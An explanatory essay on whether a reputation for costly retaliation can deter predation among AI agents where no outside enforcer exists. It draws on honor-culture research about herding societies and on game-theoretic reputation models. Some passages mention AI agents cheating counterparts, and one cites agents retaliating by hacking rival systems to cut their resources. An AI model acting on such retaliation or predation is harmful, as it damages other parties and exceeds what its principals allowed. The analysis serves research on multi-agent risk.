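# Can a reputation for costly retaliation deter predation among AI agents when no outside enforcer exists?

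## How a reputation for retaliation is supposed to deter

Deterrence by reputation is a way of protecting property and agreements where no police force or court will. A person, clan or firm becomes known for striking back at anyone who robs or cheats it, and would-be robbers go elsewhere. Social scientists have studied the idea mainly in herding societies with weak states. It now also applies to AI agents, programs that pursue a task by choosing and carrying out actions themselves, because they have started to deal with one another in places that nobody polices.

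A thief can drive off in a night the animals that a herder's family took years to raise, while a farmer's field stays where it is. Help is often far away. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues describe the frontier South of the United States as a place where law enforcement was inadequate, corrupt or too distant to matter, and they quote a North Carolina proverb that every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth". A herder there could ride after the thief, but the chase might take days and leave him wounded, which could easily be a greater loss than the animal. If only that theft mattered, he would do better to let the animal go. But his neighbors would notice, and in the Old South, Cohen and colleagues write, a man who let himself be pushed around without answering was admitting that he was an easy mark.

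Predation means taking or destroying what another agent holds, or cheating it, for one's own gain. Costly retaliation means harming a predator in return, in a way that leaves oneself immediately worse off overall. A herder who gains more by recovering a stolen cow than he loses in the effort is only recovering property, and that gain explains his action without any appeal to reputation. A retaliatory reputation is the belief of others, drawn from an agent's past behavior, that it will retaliate if someone preys on it. An external enforcer is a third party, such as a state or a platform, that can identify and punish wrongdoers. Where no such enforcer exists, some societies have developed a culture of honor, a set of norms under which people must answer theft or insult with revenge or lose standing. The logic of deterrence does not depend on how well the herding evidence supports that account.

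### Two kinds of reputation

Conduct reputation is what others believe about whether an agent cooperates and keeps its promises, and they use it to choose partners. This is what people usually mean by a good reputation. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2019) models both conduct reputation and a reputation for retaliation. Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to pay into a joint project. Afterwards, each may pay a further sum to hurt the other. The same two people rarely meet twice, so nobody can rely on punishing a partner in a later meeting, and any discipline depends on gossip.

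If people gossip about who contributed, they work with known contributors and avoid known cheats, so a cheat loses future partners. If they gossip instead about who retaliated when a partner failed to contribute, they cooperate with those who retaliated and cheat those who did not. Broadstreet's *Revenge*, an essay on the same research, gives the rule for this harsher society as "punish cheaters, cheat on the 'suckers'". Under the right conditions, either kind of gossip keeps most people cooperating most of the time, so the lack of an outside enforcer does not by itself make revenge necessary.

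Avoidance and fear of retaliation protect against different things. Avoidance works on someone who wants to deal with you. A cattle thief does not need the herder's consent, and if he has no wish to trade with the herder or the herder's friends, their refusal does not hurt him. Fear of retaliation can still deter him. But a reputation for retaliation is not evidence about whether someone is honest. In the harsher society, nobody would find it odd for a man to avenge every slight and also rob his weaker neighbors.

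In Fouka and Schläpfer's model, suppose one group keeps order by retaliation and the other by avoidance. If the groups do not share gossip and cannot tell each other's individual members apart, members of the retaliating group cheat the others every time. The victims have no reason to accept a loss in order to punish, because their own group does not value punishment, and the cheats' group does not care how its members treat outsiders. Cooperation becomes possible without shared gossip if each group learns to recognize individual outsiders and remembers how they treated its own members, but only if members of the two groups meet often enough.

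Most of the economic writing on AI agents concerns reputation for good conduct. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) treat this reputation as capital because a good record brings in business. They find that it does less to restrain an agent that can easily drop its name and start again. A reputation for retaliation is also capital, but its return is the thefts it prevents, which are much harder to count than the business a good record brings in.

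### What deterrence requires

Whether retaliation is worthwhile depends on what happens later, so game theorists treat the situation as a repeated game, in which players face the same kind of encounter again and again and can base their actions on what happened before. Later payoffs usually count for less than present ones. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next period relative to the present one. If d is 0.9, ten units next season count as 9 today, and ten units the season after count as 8.1. Ten units in every season from the next one onward add up to 10 × d/(1 − d), which is 90 if d is 0.9 and 10 if d is 0.5. A low d can represent impatience or doubt that there will be a next season.

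Deterrence then needs one thing to be true of the predator and another to be true of the victim. Start with the predator, who stands to gain g from an attack. The victim identifies the attacker with probability p and, having done so, retaliates with probability r, in which case the attacker loses L. A predator who cares only about expected gain holds back if

g < p × r × L.

The reputation enters through r, which is the predator's own estimate, made from whatever it has heard about the victim.

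The victim's choice comes after the attack. The stolen animal is gone whatever happens next, so it drops out of the sum. Retaliation costs c now. Letting the matter pass costs nothing now but marks the victim as easy prey, and brings a further theft worth l in every later period. The victim therefore retaliates if

c ≤ l × d/(1 − d).

Suppose an animal is worth 10 to both the thief and the herder, so g = 10 and l = 10. Retaliating costs the herder c = 15 and the thief L = 40. The herder identifies the thief half the time, so p = 0.5. The thief's expected loss is then 0.5 × r × 40, or 20r, which exceeds the gain of 10 only if r is above 0.5. The thief must therefore think revenge is more likely than not once he is identified. Retaliation is worthwhile for the herder if 15 is no more than 10 × d/(1 − d), which holds if d is at least 0.6. A future without theft is worth 10 to the herder at d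 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of retaliating, and 90 at d = 0.9, which is six times the cost.

A thief who knew the herder's costs and patience could work out whether the herder would retaliate. He would expect revenge if d was above 0.6 and ignore the threat if it was below, and he would learn nothing new from the herder's history. History matters because thieves usually cannot observe costs or patience, but they can see that the herder rode out the last two times. This also makes bluffing possible. A herder with little to gain from a single act of revenge may carry it out so that thieves mistake him for someone who always retaliates. Game theorists have built formal models of toughness on this possibility.

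The threshold does not depend on the seemingly extreme assumption that a single unanswered theft ruins the victim's reputation for good. In Fouka and Schläpfer's version, a victim who fails to punish can repair the damage by punishing next time. With the herder's numbers, letting the thief go saves him 15 today. Next season he loses another animal, worth 10, and spends 15 on the revenge he put off, for a total of 25, discounted once. Revenge today is at least as good if 15 ≤ 25d, which gives the same threshold as before, d ≥ 0.6.

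Their model also includes players who cheat whatever the consequences, and this does change the answer, because a reputation for retaliation can't deter them. If one potential thief in five is like that, reputation saves the herder the 25 only four times in five, and d has to be at least 0.75. If two in five are like that, d has to be 1, meaning the herder cares about the distant future as much as about today. If the share is any higher, no amount of patience makes retaliation worthwhile. Rare attacks also raise the d required. If thieves would try a herder only one season in three, the herder has on average about 3.3 units a season to protect instead of 10, and needs a d of about 0.82.

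The cost c includes the ride and anything that happens to the avenger afterwards, such as a counterattack or a prison sentence. A half-effective external enforcer can therefore make matters worse for people who rely on retaliation. Broadstreet points out that courts in such a society punish the avenger along with the original offender, which undercuts the informal system, and theft may rise for a while as a result. If the herder expects a fine of 10 for his revenge, c rises to 25 and the d he needs rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. Norms of honor lower the net cost of revenge. If neighbors despise a man who does nothing, and he minds their contempt as much as a loss of 5, the net cost falls to 10 and a d of 0.5 is enough. AI agents don't face this kind of social pressure unless someone builds an equivalent.

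### AI agents with no sheriff

The agents are mostly language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One company may run all the agents, or several companies may accept a shared set of rules. What the study calls open environments have no central authority, and agents there meet counterparties that nobody vouches for.

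Some agents already work in settings without an outside enforcer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, let people send agents onto the open web to check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems, with no preset list of acceptable counterparties. In AI Village, a long-running project by the organization Sage, agents that had to contact outside agents built their own public contact page and listed themselves in agent directories. Mastercard started a service for purchases by AI agents in Australia the same month OpenClaw was released, but this is a poor example of a setting without enforcement, because the merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase and have ways of dealing with a bad customer.

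As of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues report, organizations that own many agents rarely connect them by design, and agents that face the public usually work within narrow limits. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a larger agent economy to emerge, with trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. They describe two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The assistants bargain, and one gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on its user's other requests. A predatory assistant could take the payment and book the accommodation anyway. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point to higher stakes. Groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, and the researchers expect to see such groups in energy management and transport networks.

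Ordinary law still binds the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. But somebody has to find the principal and show that it was responsible for what the agent did. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), it is harder to determine who is responsible for an agent than for older software because agents are cheap to create and work across organizational boundaries. A wronged agent may have about as little practical access to a court as the frontier herder did.

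The quantities in the herder example carry over fairly well to AI agents. The cost c would be money, computing time or delay to the agent's own task, and L would be whatever harm it could do to the other side. That harm could be severe. Hammond and colleagues mention hacking a rival system to limit its resources or its capacity to operate. They also briefly discuss reputations for retaliation. Giving agents lasting identifiers would make reputation systems possible, and an agent could then build a record of carrying out costly threats. They doubt that this would often work, because the agent must bear the cost each time and also escape punishment for what it did. In other words, they expect c to be high. That is a reasonable guess about agents on a well-run platform, but a weaker one about open environments, where there may be nobody to punish them.

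Deterrence faces other obstacles besides high costs. Copying threatens the predator's condition, because a principal who can delete a thieving agent and start another under a clean name may never bear the loss L. Unprovable identity threatens the same condition by lowering p. With the herder's numbers, if p is 0.25 or less, the thief's expected loss is no more than the 10 he gains, even when revenge is certain. Unequal horizons threaten the victim's condition, because an agent whose task ends soon has almost no later thefts to prevent, and a more patient predator that knows this has little reason to believe its threats.

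## What herding societies show

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen gave the herding argument its best-known form in *Culture of Honor* (1996). They argued that white men in the South of the United States killed more often than white men in the North because the South's early settlers had lived by herding. Later researchers have found a good deal of evidence that herding peoples value revenge and take it. Evidence that revenge protected their animals, which is the part of the argument that matters for AI agents, is much harder to find.

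### From livestock to honor

Nisbett and Cohen begin with people whose wealth is easy to steal and whom no state protects. In those conditions a man gains by looking dangerous. But serious raids may be years apart, so he needs other occasions to show that he would retaliate. As Nisbett explained in The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, herders use ordinary public quarrels to make it known that nobody should trifle with them. An insult can then serve as a test with less at stake than a raid. A man who tolerates an insult to his wife may also tolerate the loss of a cow, but if he answers the insult, would-be thieves raise their estimate of r, the chance that he would take revenge, before anyone has stolen anything.

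Many settlers in the American South were Scots-Irish, Protestants from Ulster in the north of Ireland whose families had earlier lived along the border between England and Scotland. The two kingdoms fought openly for much of the period from 1296 to 1551, and Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, describes the borderlands and Ulster as places where punishment by the state was a foreign idea. More than 200,000 Scots-Irish crossed the Atlantic between 1717 and 1775. Coastal land was already taken or too expensive, so they moved on to the backcountry. Courts and sheriffs were again weak in the southern backcountry.

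Nisbett and Cohen argue that the norms outlived the conditions that had made them useful. Cohen and colleagues cite an observer who wrote in 1934 that in much of the South no court would convict a killer if the victim had insulted him and then ignored a warning to take it back. In later surveys, southern white men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it in defense of a home or in answer to an affront. The South also has more killings that grow out of arguments than the North, but not more killings during robberies or burglaries. If the norms did persist, people may keep taking revenge long after it has stopped protecting anything, so the fact that they take revenge is not evidence that it works.

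### The taste for revenge

The widest test of the link between herding and revenge is *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, by Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025). They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of how more than 1,200 peoples lived before industrialization, to calculate how much of their living 1,127 of those peoples got from herd animals such as sheep, cattle, horses and camels. The average was 14 percent, and only about one society in twenty got more than half its living that way. They then linked these figures to people alive today by language and place of residence.

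Cao and colleagues relied partly on the Global Preferences Survey, which asked people how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, how willing they were to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and whether they would avenge a serious injustice at the first opportunity. Each question specified that acting might come at a cost, so the answers reflect willingness to retaliate at a cost and not just anger. The researchers compared nearly 74,000 respondents in different regions of the same countries. Where ancestral herding was one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher, people's combined score for punishment and revenge was 7.3 percent of a standard deviation higher, which is a small difference between any two people. The question that used the word "revenge" gave the weakest of the three results, at 4.8 percent, and it was only marginally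 significant.

Folktales show the same pattern. Cao and colleagues searched the folktales of about 1,100 societies for ideas such as retaliation, toughness and punishment. Going from no dependence on herding to complete dependence was associated with an increase of 16 to 22 percentage points in the average probability that such an idea appeared. Because a word like "punishment" could also refer to a working court, they had a language model, GPT-4o, reread the story summaries in context, and the result held. In a smaller sample of 60 societies, herding peoples were also more accepting of violence, mainly against people outside the local community.

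Cohen and colleagues ran experiments to see how people behave when provoked, which surveys and stories don't show. In the first, 83 white male students at the University of Michigan, about half of them from the South, each walked down a narrow hallway to hand in a form. On the way back, each student in the insult group met a man working for the researchers, who slammed a file drawer, bumped the student with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". Observers judged that 85 percent of the insulted southerners looked at least as angry as amused, against 35 percent of the insulted northerners. The students then finished a story in which a man at a party sees an acquaintance trying to kiss his fiancée. Of the insulted southerners, 75 percent ended it with an injury or a threat, against 20 percent of the southerners who weren't insulted. Among northerners, 41 percent of those insulted and 55 percent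 of the others did so, a difference that could easily be chance. The insult had no such effect on tasks that did not involve an affront, such as completing words or reading emotions in photographs.

In a second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in southerners who were not insulted. In northerners it went up by 33 percent with the insult and 39 percent without. Testosterone, which the researchers took as a sign of readiness for a contest, rose by 12 percent in insulted southerners and by 4 to 6 percent in the other three groups.

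Some of the insulted men had two witnesses and others had none. Cohen and colleagues did not find stronger reactions in front of witnesses, though they had expected to, since an insult nobody else knows about does no harm to a man's reputation. A man who retaliates only to protect his reputation ought to care who is watching, so the result fits an ingrained response better than a calculated one.

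An ingrained response may deter theft better than a calculated one. A herder who weighs whether revenge is worthwhile will sometimes decide that it isn't, and thieves can count on that, whereas one who loses his temper will retaliate anyway. Still, a rise in cortisol is very different from a revenge killing, and nobody had stolen anything from these students. They were also well-off young men who had chosen to study in the North. The researchers suspect that this made the regional difference smaller than in the general population, which is plausible but untested here.

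Herding may encourage aggression even without a code of honor. Moritz (2008), in *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa*, argues that the work itself can make people bold and domineering. A boy who spends his days alone in the bush, making bulls obey him with a stick, may carry the same manner into his dealings with people. Moritz cites a study of two villages in the Peruvian Andes where every family both farmed and herded. At ages five to seven, nine children who mostly herded already differed in personality from nine who mostly farmed, though this is a tiny sample. The explanation also fits working herders better than it fits the Michigan students, few of whom are likely to have herded animals.

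### Where courts were weak

If people take up revenge because the law fails them, they should give it up where the law improves. Grosjean tested this using the first US census, taken in 1790, which has information on settlers' countries of origin for 147 counties. She compared the Scots-Irish share of each county's population with its homicide rate between 2000 and 2007, controlling for income, education, inequality, slavery and other likely causes. In the Deep South, one additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with a 25 percent higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or 18 percent after controlling for differences between states. She found no such association in the North, although historical records suggest that at the start of the nineteenth century the settlers were as violent in New England as in Virginia.

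Grosjean measured the strength of early institutions by the number of newspapers per person in 1840 and by the age of the county, because only an incorporated county could have its own sheriff and courts. In a county with average values on both, an additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with a 15 percent higher rate of homicides by white offenders. The estimate rose to 80 percent for a hypothetical county with the lowest recorded values on both measures and fell below zero for one with the highest.

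Weak institutions were not associated with more homicide where there were no Scots-Irish settlers. German settlers were not associated with more homicide either, though they had come at about the same time and for similar reasons. So neither the settlers' background nor weak law explains the violence by itself. But the Deep South results rest on only about forty counties, and Grosjean warns that an unmeasured cause could explain both the weak institutions and the killings.

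The evidence that herding leads to violence is weaker than the evidence that weak law does. In an earlier version of her paper, Grosjean counted sheep and hogs per person in 1840. Livestock did not predict homicide across the whole sample, either alone or in combination with Scots-Irish settlement, and the combination mattered only in the South. Nisbett and his colleagues had earlier reported more homicide in southern counties whose land suited herding than in those that suited crops, but Chu, Rivera and Loftin re-examined that claim in *Herding and Homicide* (2000) and did not find the link robust. Grosjean likewise concludes that earlier work had struggled to tie homicide firmly to ecology, particular settlers or social organization taken one at a time. This matters less for AI agents than it might seem, because the conditions that carry over to them are property that is easy to take and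 nobody to enforce the rules. Grosjean's evidence supports the role of missing enforcement fairly well.

She also checked whether counties settled by the Scots-Irish had more robbery, to rule out general lawlessness, and found no consistent difference. If a reputation for violence still protected property, robbery should have been rarer in the Deep South, but she detected no such effect. Today's robbers are unlikely to know or care who settled a county in 1790, however, so the test is weak evidence about a frontier where everybody knew which families were dangerous.

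Between 1980 and 2007, the link between Scots-Irish settlement and southern homicide weakened by about 3.4 percent a year, a rate at which it would halve in roughly twenty years. Southerners of Scots-Irish descent born before 1953 also stand out more than younger ones for keeping guns and for distrusting the federal government and the Supreme Court. Grosjean argues that this is because parents stop passing on the norms once courts and police make them unnecessary.

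### After the first attack

Armed conflict is closer to raiding between groups than homicide between acquaintances is. Cao and colleagues studied records of armed conflict around the world from 1989 to 2016, covering about 7,000 language groups and excluding wars between states. Within the same country, groups whose ancestors had relied more on herding had more conflict. Groups one standard deviation higher in ancestral herding had about 0.13 more conflict events over the period. This difference is modest, but it remained after they accounted for nomadism, religion, ethnic divisions and political exclusion.

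The timing of conflict is more informative about deterrence than the total. Herding and non-herding groups were equally likely to see conflict after a year of peace, but herding groups were much more likely to see it after a year with conflict. The effect was strongest in the ten days after an incident and had almost vanished after forty. The researchers connect this speed with anthropologists' reports that herders strike back quickly so that the enemy knows which wrong they are avenging.

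Cao and colleagues searched almost 130,000 descriptions of conflict events in Africa for words related to punishment, retaliation and revenge, and found 1,973 matches. This is certainly an undercount, since many descriptions are very brief. Ancestral herding strongly predicted which groups had conflicts with a stated revenge motive, and it had almost no relation to conflicts without one. An unmeasured feature of herding regions, such as bad local government, could explain the whole pattern only if it prolonged conflicts without starting them, and did so only where revenge was involved, which would be fairly unusual.

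The equal rates of conflict after a peaceful year are consistent with deterrence, as Cao and colleagues say, but they don't establish that the fear of revenge deters. Suppose that herds tempt raiders more than fields do, so that without any fear of revenge a herding group would face 15 attacks in the time a farming group faces 10. If both groups in fact face 10, the fear of revenge has prevented 5. But if herds don't provoke more armed attacks than fields do, 10 attacks on each means that it has prevented none. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how often raiders attack herders who are not known for revenge, and the conflict records don't include that.

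The records also miss most of what herders fear. Cao and colleagues' global data include an event only if at least one person died and the fighting between the parties killed at least 25 people in some calendar year. Cattle thefts in which nobody dies are therefore left out. Cao and colleagues also assign each event to the territory where it took place, so a raid counts the same whether the local group suffered it or carried it out.

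The results do show that retaliation harms both sides. Conflicts involving groups with a herding past last longer, and an avenger who expects retaliation in return must include it in c, the cost of his revenge.

Two further findings suggest that people in such societies take care not to start trouble. Cao and colleagues point out that in Cohen and Nisbett's experiments, southerners were more polite than northerners until someone insulted them. In the Global Preferences Survey, people with herding ancestors were also more inclined to believe that others have good intentions. Cao and colleagues suggest that where a wrong can set off a spiral of violence, people take special care not to commit one, though they admit that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result. People still sometimes attack first, because someone misunderstands a threat or because a leader expects a quick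 gain and leaves others to bear most of the harm. The second problem also applies to AI agents, whose principals may lose very little when an agent comes to harm.

### Did vengeful herders lose fewer animals?

A direct test would compare how many animals are stolen over several years from herders known for taking revenge and from herders who are not, with similar herds in similar country. The survey, homicide and armed conflict research does not make this comparison. Even if it did, the results would be hard to interpret, because herders who suffer many thefts may become vengeful as a result, which would make revenge look useless even if it worked.

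Moritz comes closer to the outcome because he studied cattle theft itself, among the FulBe Mare'en, a herding people in northern Cameroon. They respond differently to different kinds of thief. They fight off Musgum fishermen, whose raids kill the most people. They catch former employees who steal cattle and take them to the police. A FulBe who steals from another FulBe faces social sanctions, but they tolerate theft from herds whose owners live elsewhere. They run away from heavily armed robbers if they can, and those robbers cause the largest losses of livestock.

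It is awkward for the theory that herders known for fierceness lose most to the opponents they cannot hurt. In the terms used earlier, L is close to zero for a gang with automatic weapons, and no belief about the herders' character can make up for that. Fighting back against the fishermen may still be worthwhile. FulBe herders have killed many raiders with bows and poisoned arrows, and many herders have died doing so. But they were mostly defending animals they still had, whereas costly retaliation comes after the animals are gone.

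The FulBe also complicate the link between protecting herds and being touchy about insults. Moritz found that a FulBe man gains honor by ignoring an insult and loses it by losing his temper, except when he immediately and fiercely defends his cattle. An earlier researcher in the same province had reported that a third of the prisoners in the regional capital were said to have stabbed someone to death for insulting their mother. Moritz came across no such code among the herders he knew. If he is right, a people can be quick to defend its property without having a culture of honor in Nisbett and Cohen's sense.

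His more basic objection is that a personal reputation deters only thieves who have heard of the person. That is likely when the thieves are neighbors, as among the Sarakatsani, shepherds in the mountains of Greece, where each man had to advertise his readiness to fight. In most African herding societies the main danger comes from raiders of other ethnic groups, who do not know which individual owns the cattle but may know which group he belongs to. Moritz reports that some subgroups of the FulBe lose more cattle than others, and that a group's reputation for aggressiveness matters more there than any one man's. This is about as close as the evidence comes to connecting a retaliatory reputation with theft. However, he gives no figures, and the subgroups may differ in other ways, such as where they graze their cattle.

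Relying on a group's reputation creates a problem that a lone herder does not have. Each warrior bears his own share of c, possibly his life, while everyone in the group enjoys the resulting safety, so each man would rather stay home and let the others go. Mathew and Boyd found part of the solution among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya. Their *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011) describes raiding parties of several hundred men, many of whom were not relatives or close acquaintances. Communities beat or fined those who deserted or hung back. Moritz adds that the Turkana defend themselves collectively against raiders from the neighboring Pokot, and that their council of elders banishes thieves from within its own section of the tribe. The threat to outsiders therefore depended on enforcement within the group, even without a state. The Turkana used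 the same organization to steal cattle. African herders have long used raids to rebuild herds after heavy losses, so a people known for aggression may have earned that reputation by preying on others as much as by retaliating.

Corsica was famous for its vendettas in the nineteenth century, yet Gould found in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display* (2000) that most killings there did not lead to a revenge killing. So r, the chance that a wrong brings revenge, was low. Successful deterrence can't explain the low rate, because these killings had already taken place. A low r can still deter if revenge is severe enough. If a stolen animal is worth 10 and the chance of revenge is one in five, a thief holds back if he stands to lose more than 50 when revenge comes, and death presumably exceeds that. Corsican vendettas may therefore have deterred through rare but very severe acts, even though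 revenge was not reliable.

Another way to test whether revenge benefits avengers is to look at how they fared over their lifetimes. The Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who hunt and grow crops but do not herd, once had one of the highest homicide rates ever recorded by anthropologists, and much of the killing was revenge. For *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Reproductive Success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), Beckerman and colleagues interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors. The fiercer warriors did not have more wives or more surviving children than milder men. If a fearsome reputation had kept a man's family safe, we would expect the fiercer warriors to have had more surviving children. However, the study measured how often men raided, not how they responded when attacked, so it is stronger evidence against constant aggression than against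 a readiness to retaliate.

The Anglo-Scottish border, where the southern story begins, had a good deal of law. Leeson's *The Laws of Lawlessness* (2009) is about the reivers, the raiding families who lived on both sides of it in the sixteenth century. They robbed one another constantly, but under a shared body of customary law. On appointed days of truce, people from one side could bring complaints against people from the other, and a thief who lost his case owed compensation. Victims also had a recognized right, subject to rules, to pursue stolen animals across the border. Grosjean notes that under border custom a person who injured someone answered only to the victim or the victim's representative. It was therefore up to them to act, even where the procedure was public. Retaliation probably deterred some raids, but the reivers never relied on it alone, and nobody can now separate its effect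 from that of the truce days.

### When the clan answers for the thief

In many of these societies, an avenger could target the thief's brother or cousin, or the clan's cattle, instead of the thief. Early Irish law, which lasted in Ulster until the Tudor conquest, held a man's kin liable if he failed to pay for an offense. On the Scottish side of the border, the crown made heads of families answer for their followers. The same logic appears in modern conflicts. In one event in Cao and colleagues' African data, soldiers killed a young man for looting near Akot. His group killed six policemen and four soldiers in return, apparently with little concern for which of them had fired.

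Shared liability makes a low chance of identifying the culprit (p) much less of an obstacle. Suppose a herder can name the individual thief only one time in five, but can tell which clan the raiders came from half the time. Revenge is certain once he knows whom to target, and it inflicts a loss of 40. The stolen animal is worth 10. If only the thief himself can suffer, his expected loss is 0.2 × 40, or 8, so he steals. If the clan can suffer, its expected loss is 0.5 × 40, or 20. A thief who cares about his relatives' losses as much as his own stays at home, but one who cares half as much counts that loss as only 10, which does not exceed his gain.

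The thief's relatives still expect to lose 20 by a theft that brings him 10, so they have a reason to stop him or to hand him over afterwards. They are also much better placed to do so than the victim, since they know where to find him. Disappearing did not cancel the thief's debt, because his clan and its herds remained within reach. It was also dangerous, because a man without kin had nobody to help him guard his own animals. An AI agent has nothing like a clan unless others can tie it to its principal and make the principal pay.

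## Game theory of a reputation for toughness, and of unequal time horizons

In the herder's calculation, thieves would keep coming indefinitely. Many AI agents work on tasks that end at a known point, such as a purchase or a week of trading. A known end weakens any threat of costly retaliation, and in the simplest models it does so from the first encounter.

### The chain-store paradox

The game theorist Reinhard Selten described the problem in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has a branch in each of several towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Here the chain is the defender, the rival is the thief, and the price war is the costly retaliation, although economists call such a price war predatory.

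Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the game these payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a |
| Challenger attacks, defender gives in | b | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, defender fights | b − 1 | −1 |

A challenger does better to stay out if he thinks the chance of a fight is greater than b. This is the earlier condition for the thief to hold back, g < p × r × L, in units that make p × L equal to 1. That thief held back only if he thought revenge more likely than not, so his b is 0.5.

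Suppose there are twenty challengers and everybody knows it. When the twentieth attacks, the defender has no later challengers to deter, so he gives in and gets 0 rather than the −1 he would get from fighting. The twentieth challenger can work this out, and attacks. Fighting the nineteenth would be worthwhile only if it deterred the twentieth, which it can't, so the defender gives in to the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that even if the defender had fought every challenger so far, the next one would still confidently expect him to give in. Selten himself found it more natural for the defender to fight early on and give in only near the end, which is why he called the result a paradox.

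The argument needs a last encounter to start from. If the encounters never end, the threat to fight can be credible, as it was for a herder with a d above 0.6. But a pattern in which thieves always attack and herders always give in is also consistent, and nothing in the game favors one pattern over the other. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish two meanings of "reputation". In endless games, the word often just describes a pattern that players happen to expect. The second meaning comes from models in which past behavior is evidence about what sort of player someone is, and those are the models that resolve Selten's paradox.

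### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. Their challengers think there is a small probability, q, that the defender would rather fight than give in, perhaps because he enjoys being tough. Such a defender always fights, which makes him what game theorists call a commitment type, a player who always follows one fixed strategy. Another example is a man who avenges every insult, however much it harms him. An ordinary defender, who dislikes fighting, can now gain by imitating the tough one, because giving in even once would show that he is ordinary, and every later challenger would attack.

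With n encounters left, counting the present one, a challenger stays out if

q > bⁿ.

The rule comes from working backward again. In the last encounter an ordinary defender gives in, so only a tough one fights, and the challenger stays out if q is greater than b. Now take the encounter before it, and suppose q is less than b. An ordinary defender can't always fight here, because the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would attack anyway, and he can't always give in, because a fight would then prove toughness and he would gain by faking it. So he fights just often enough that the last challenger, after seeing a fight, puts the chance that he is tough at exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, that chance equals q divided by the total chance of a fight, so the total chance of a fight is q/b. The challenger in this earlier encounter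 stays out if q/b is greater than b, that is, if q is greater than b². Each further step back multiplies the threshold by b again.

If b = 0.5, the suspicion of toughness needed to deter a challenger is 50 percent with one encounter left, 25 percent with two, about 1.6 percent with six and about 0.8 percent with seven. A suspicion (q) of 1 percent therefore deters as long as at least seven encounters remain. In a series of 100, the first 94 challengers stay away. The 95th attacks, and the defender fights about one time in three. If the defender gives in, the last five challengers attack too. If the defender fights, the suspicion rises to about 3 percent, which is just enough to make the next challenger indifferent between attacking and staying away. Kreps and Wilson note that even a suspicion of one in a thousand deters while more than ten encounters remain.

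No fight occurs in the first 94 encounters of that series. Milgrom and Roberts find something similar in a model where challengers suspect that the defender may be following a simple rule such as "always fight". As this suspicion shrinks toward zero, the chance of a fight also goes to zero, but the chance that fear of a fight deters challengers does not. Successful deterrence may therefore leave no record, which is another reason histories of feuds and raids are poor evidence of how well revenge protects herds.

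These figures assume that a is greater than 1, meaning the defender gains more from being left alone once than he loses in a fight. The herder loses 15 by taking revenge to protect an animal worth 10, so his a is only two thirds. Kreps and Wilson find the same pattern when a is below 1 if the series is long enough, though the last few encounters are more complicated. Patience still matters, because an ordinary defender whose discount factor is below 1/(a + 1) gives in to the first attack, and challengers then stay out only if q itself is greater than b. For the herder this threshold is 0.6, as before. Challengers who would attack even if they were sure of a fight raise the threshold in Milgrom and Roberts's model, as they did in Fouka and Schläpfer's.

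Deterrence can survive even if every challenger knows that the defender is ordinary, an observation Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom. If each challenger is unsure whether the others know, it will expect the defender to fight to impress the others. The threat collapses when the defender's weakness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Kreps and Wilson consider that a very strong assumption for real life. It is for people, but it is more plausible for AI agents whose code or instructions are public. However, a programmer can deliberately build an agent that always retaliates, so q need not be tiny. If others could verify that the agent ran on that rule, it would deter them without bluffing.

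Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt for challengers to have about the defender. Fudenberg and Maskin confirmed this in 1986 for a wide range of repeated games. If challengers suspect that the defender is odd in some other way, such as rewarding those who attack on certain days, quite different behavior can follow. Deterrence is dependable only if it works no matter what other strange ideas challengers hold about the defender.

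### What a patient defender can count on

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that meets this requirement. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The opponents may hold many different beliefs about him, as long as they assign some positive probability to his being committed to the strategy he would most like to bind himself to. If he is patient enough, his average payoff in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) is at least close to what he would get by publicly binding himself to that strategy. For the herder, the strategy is to retaliate every time, and the payoff is being left alone.

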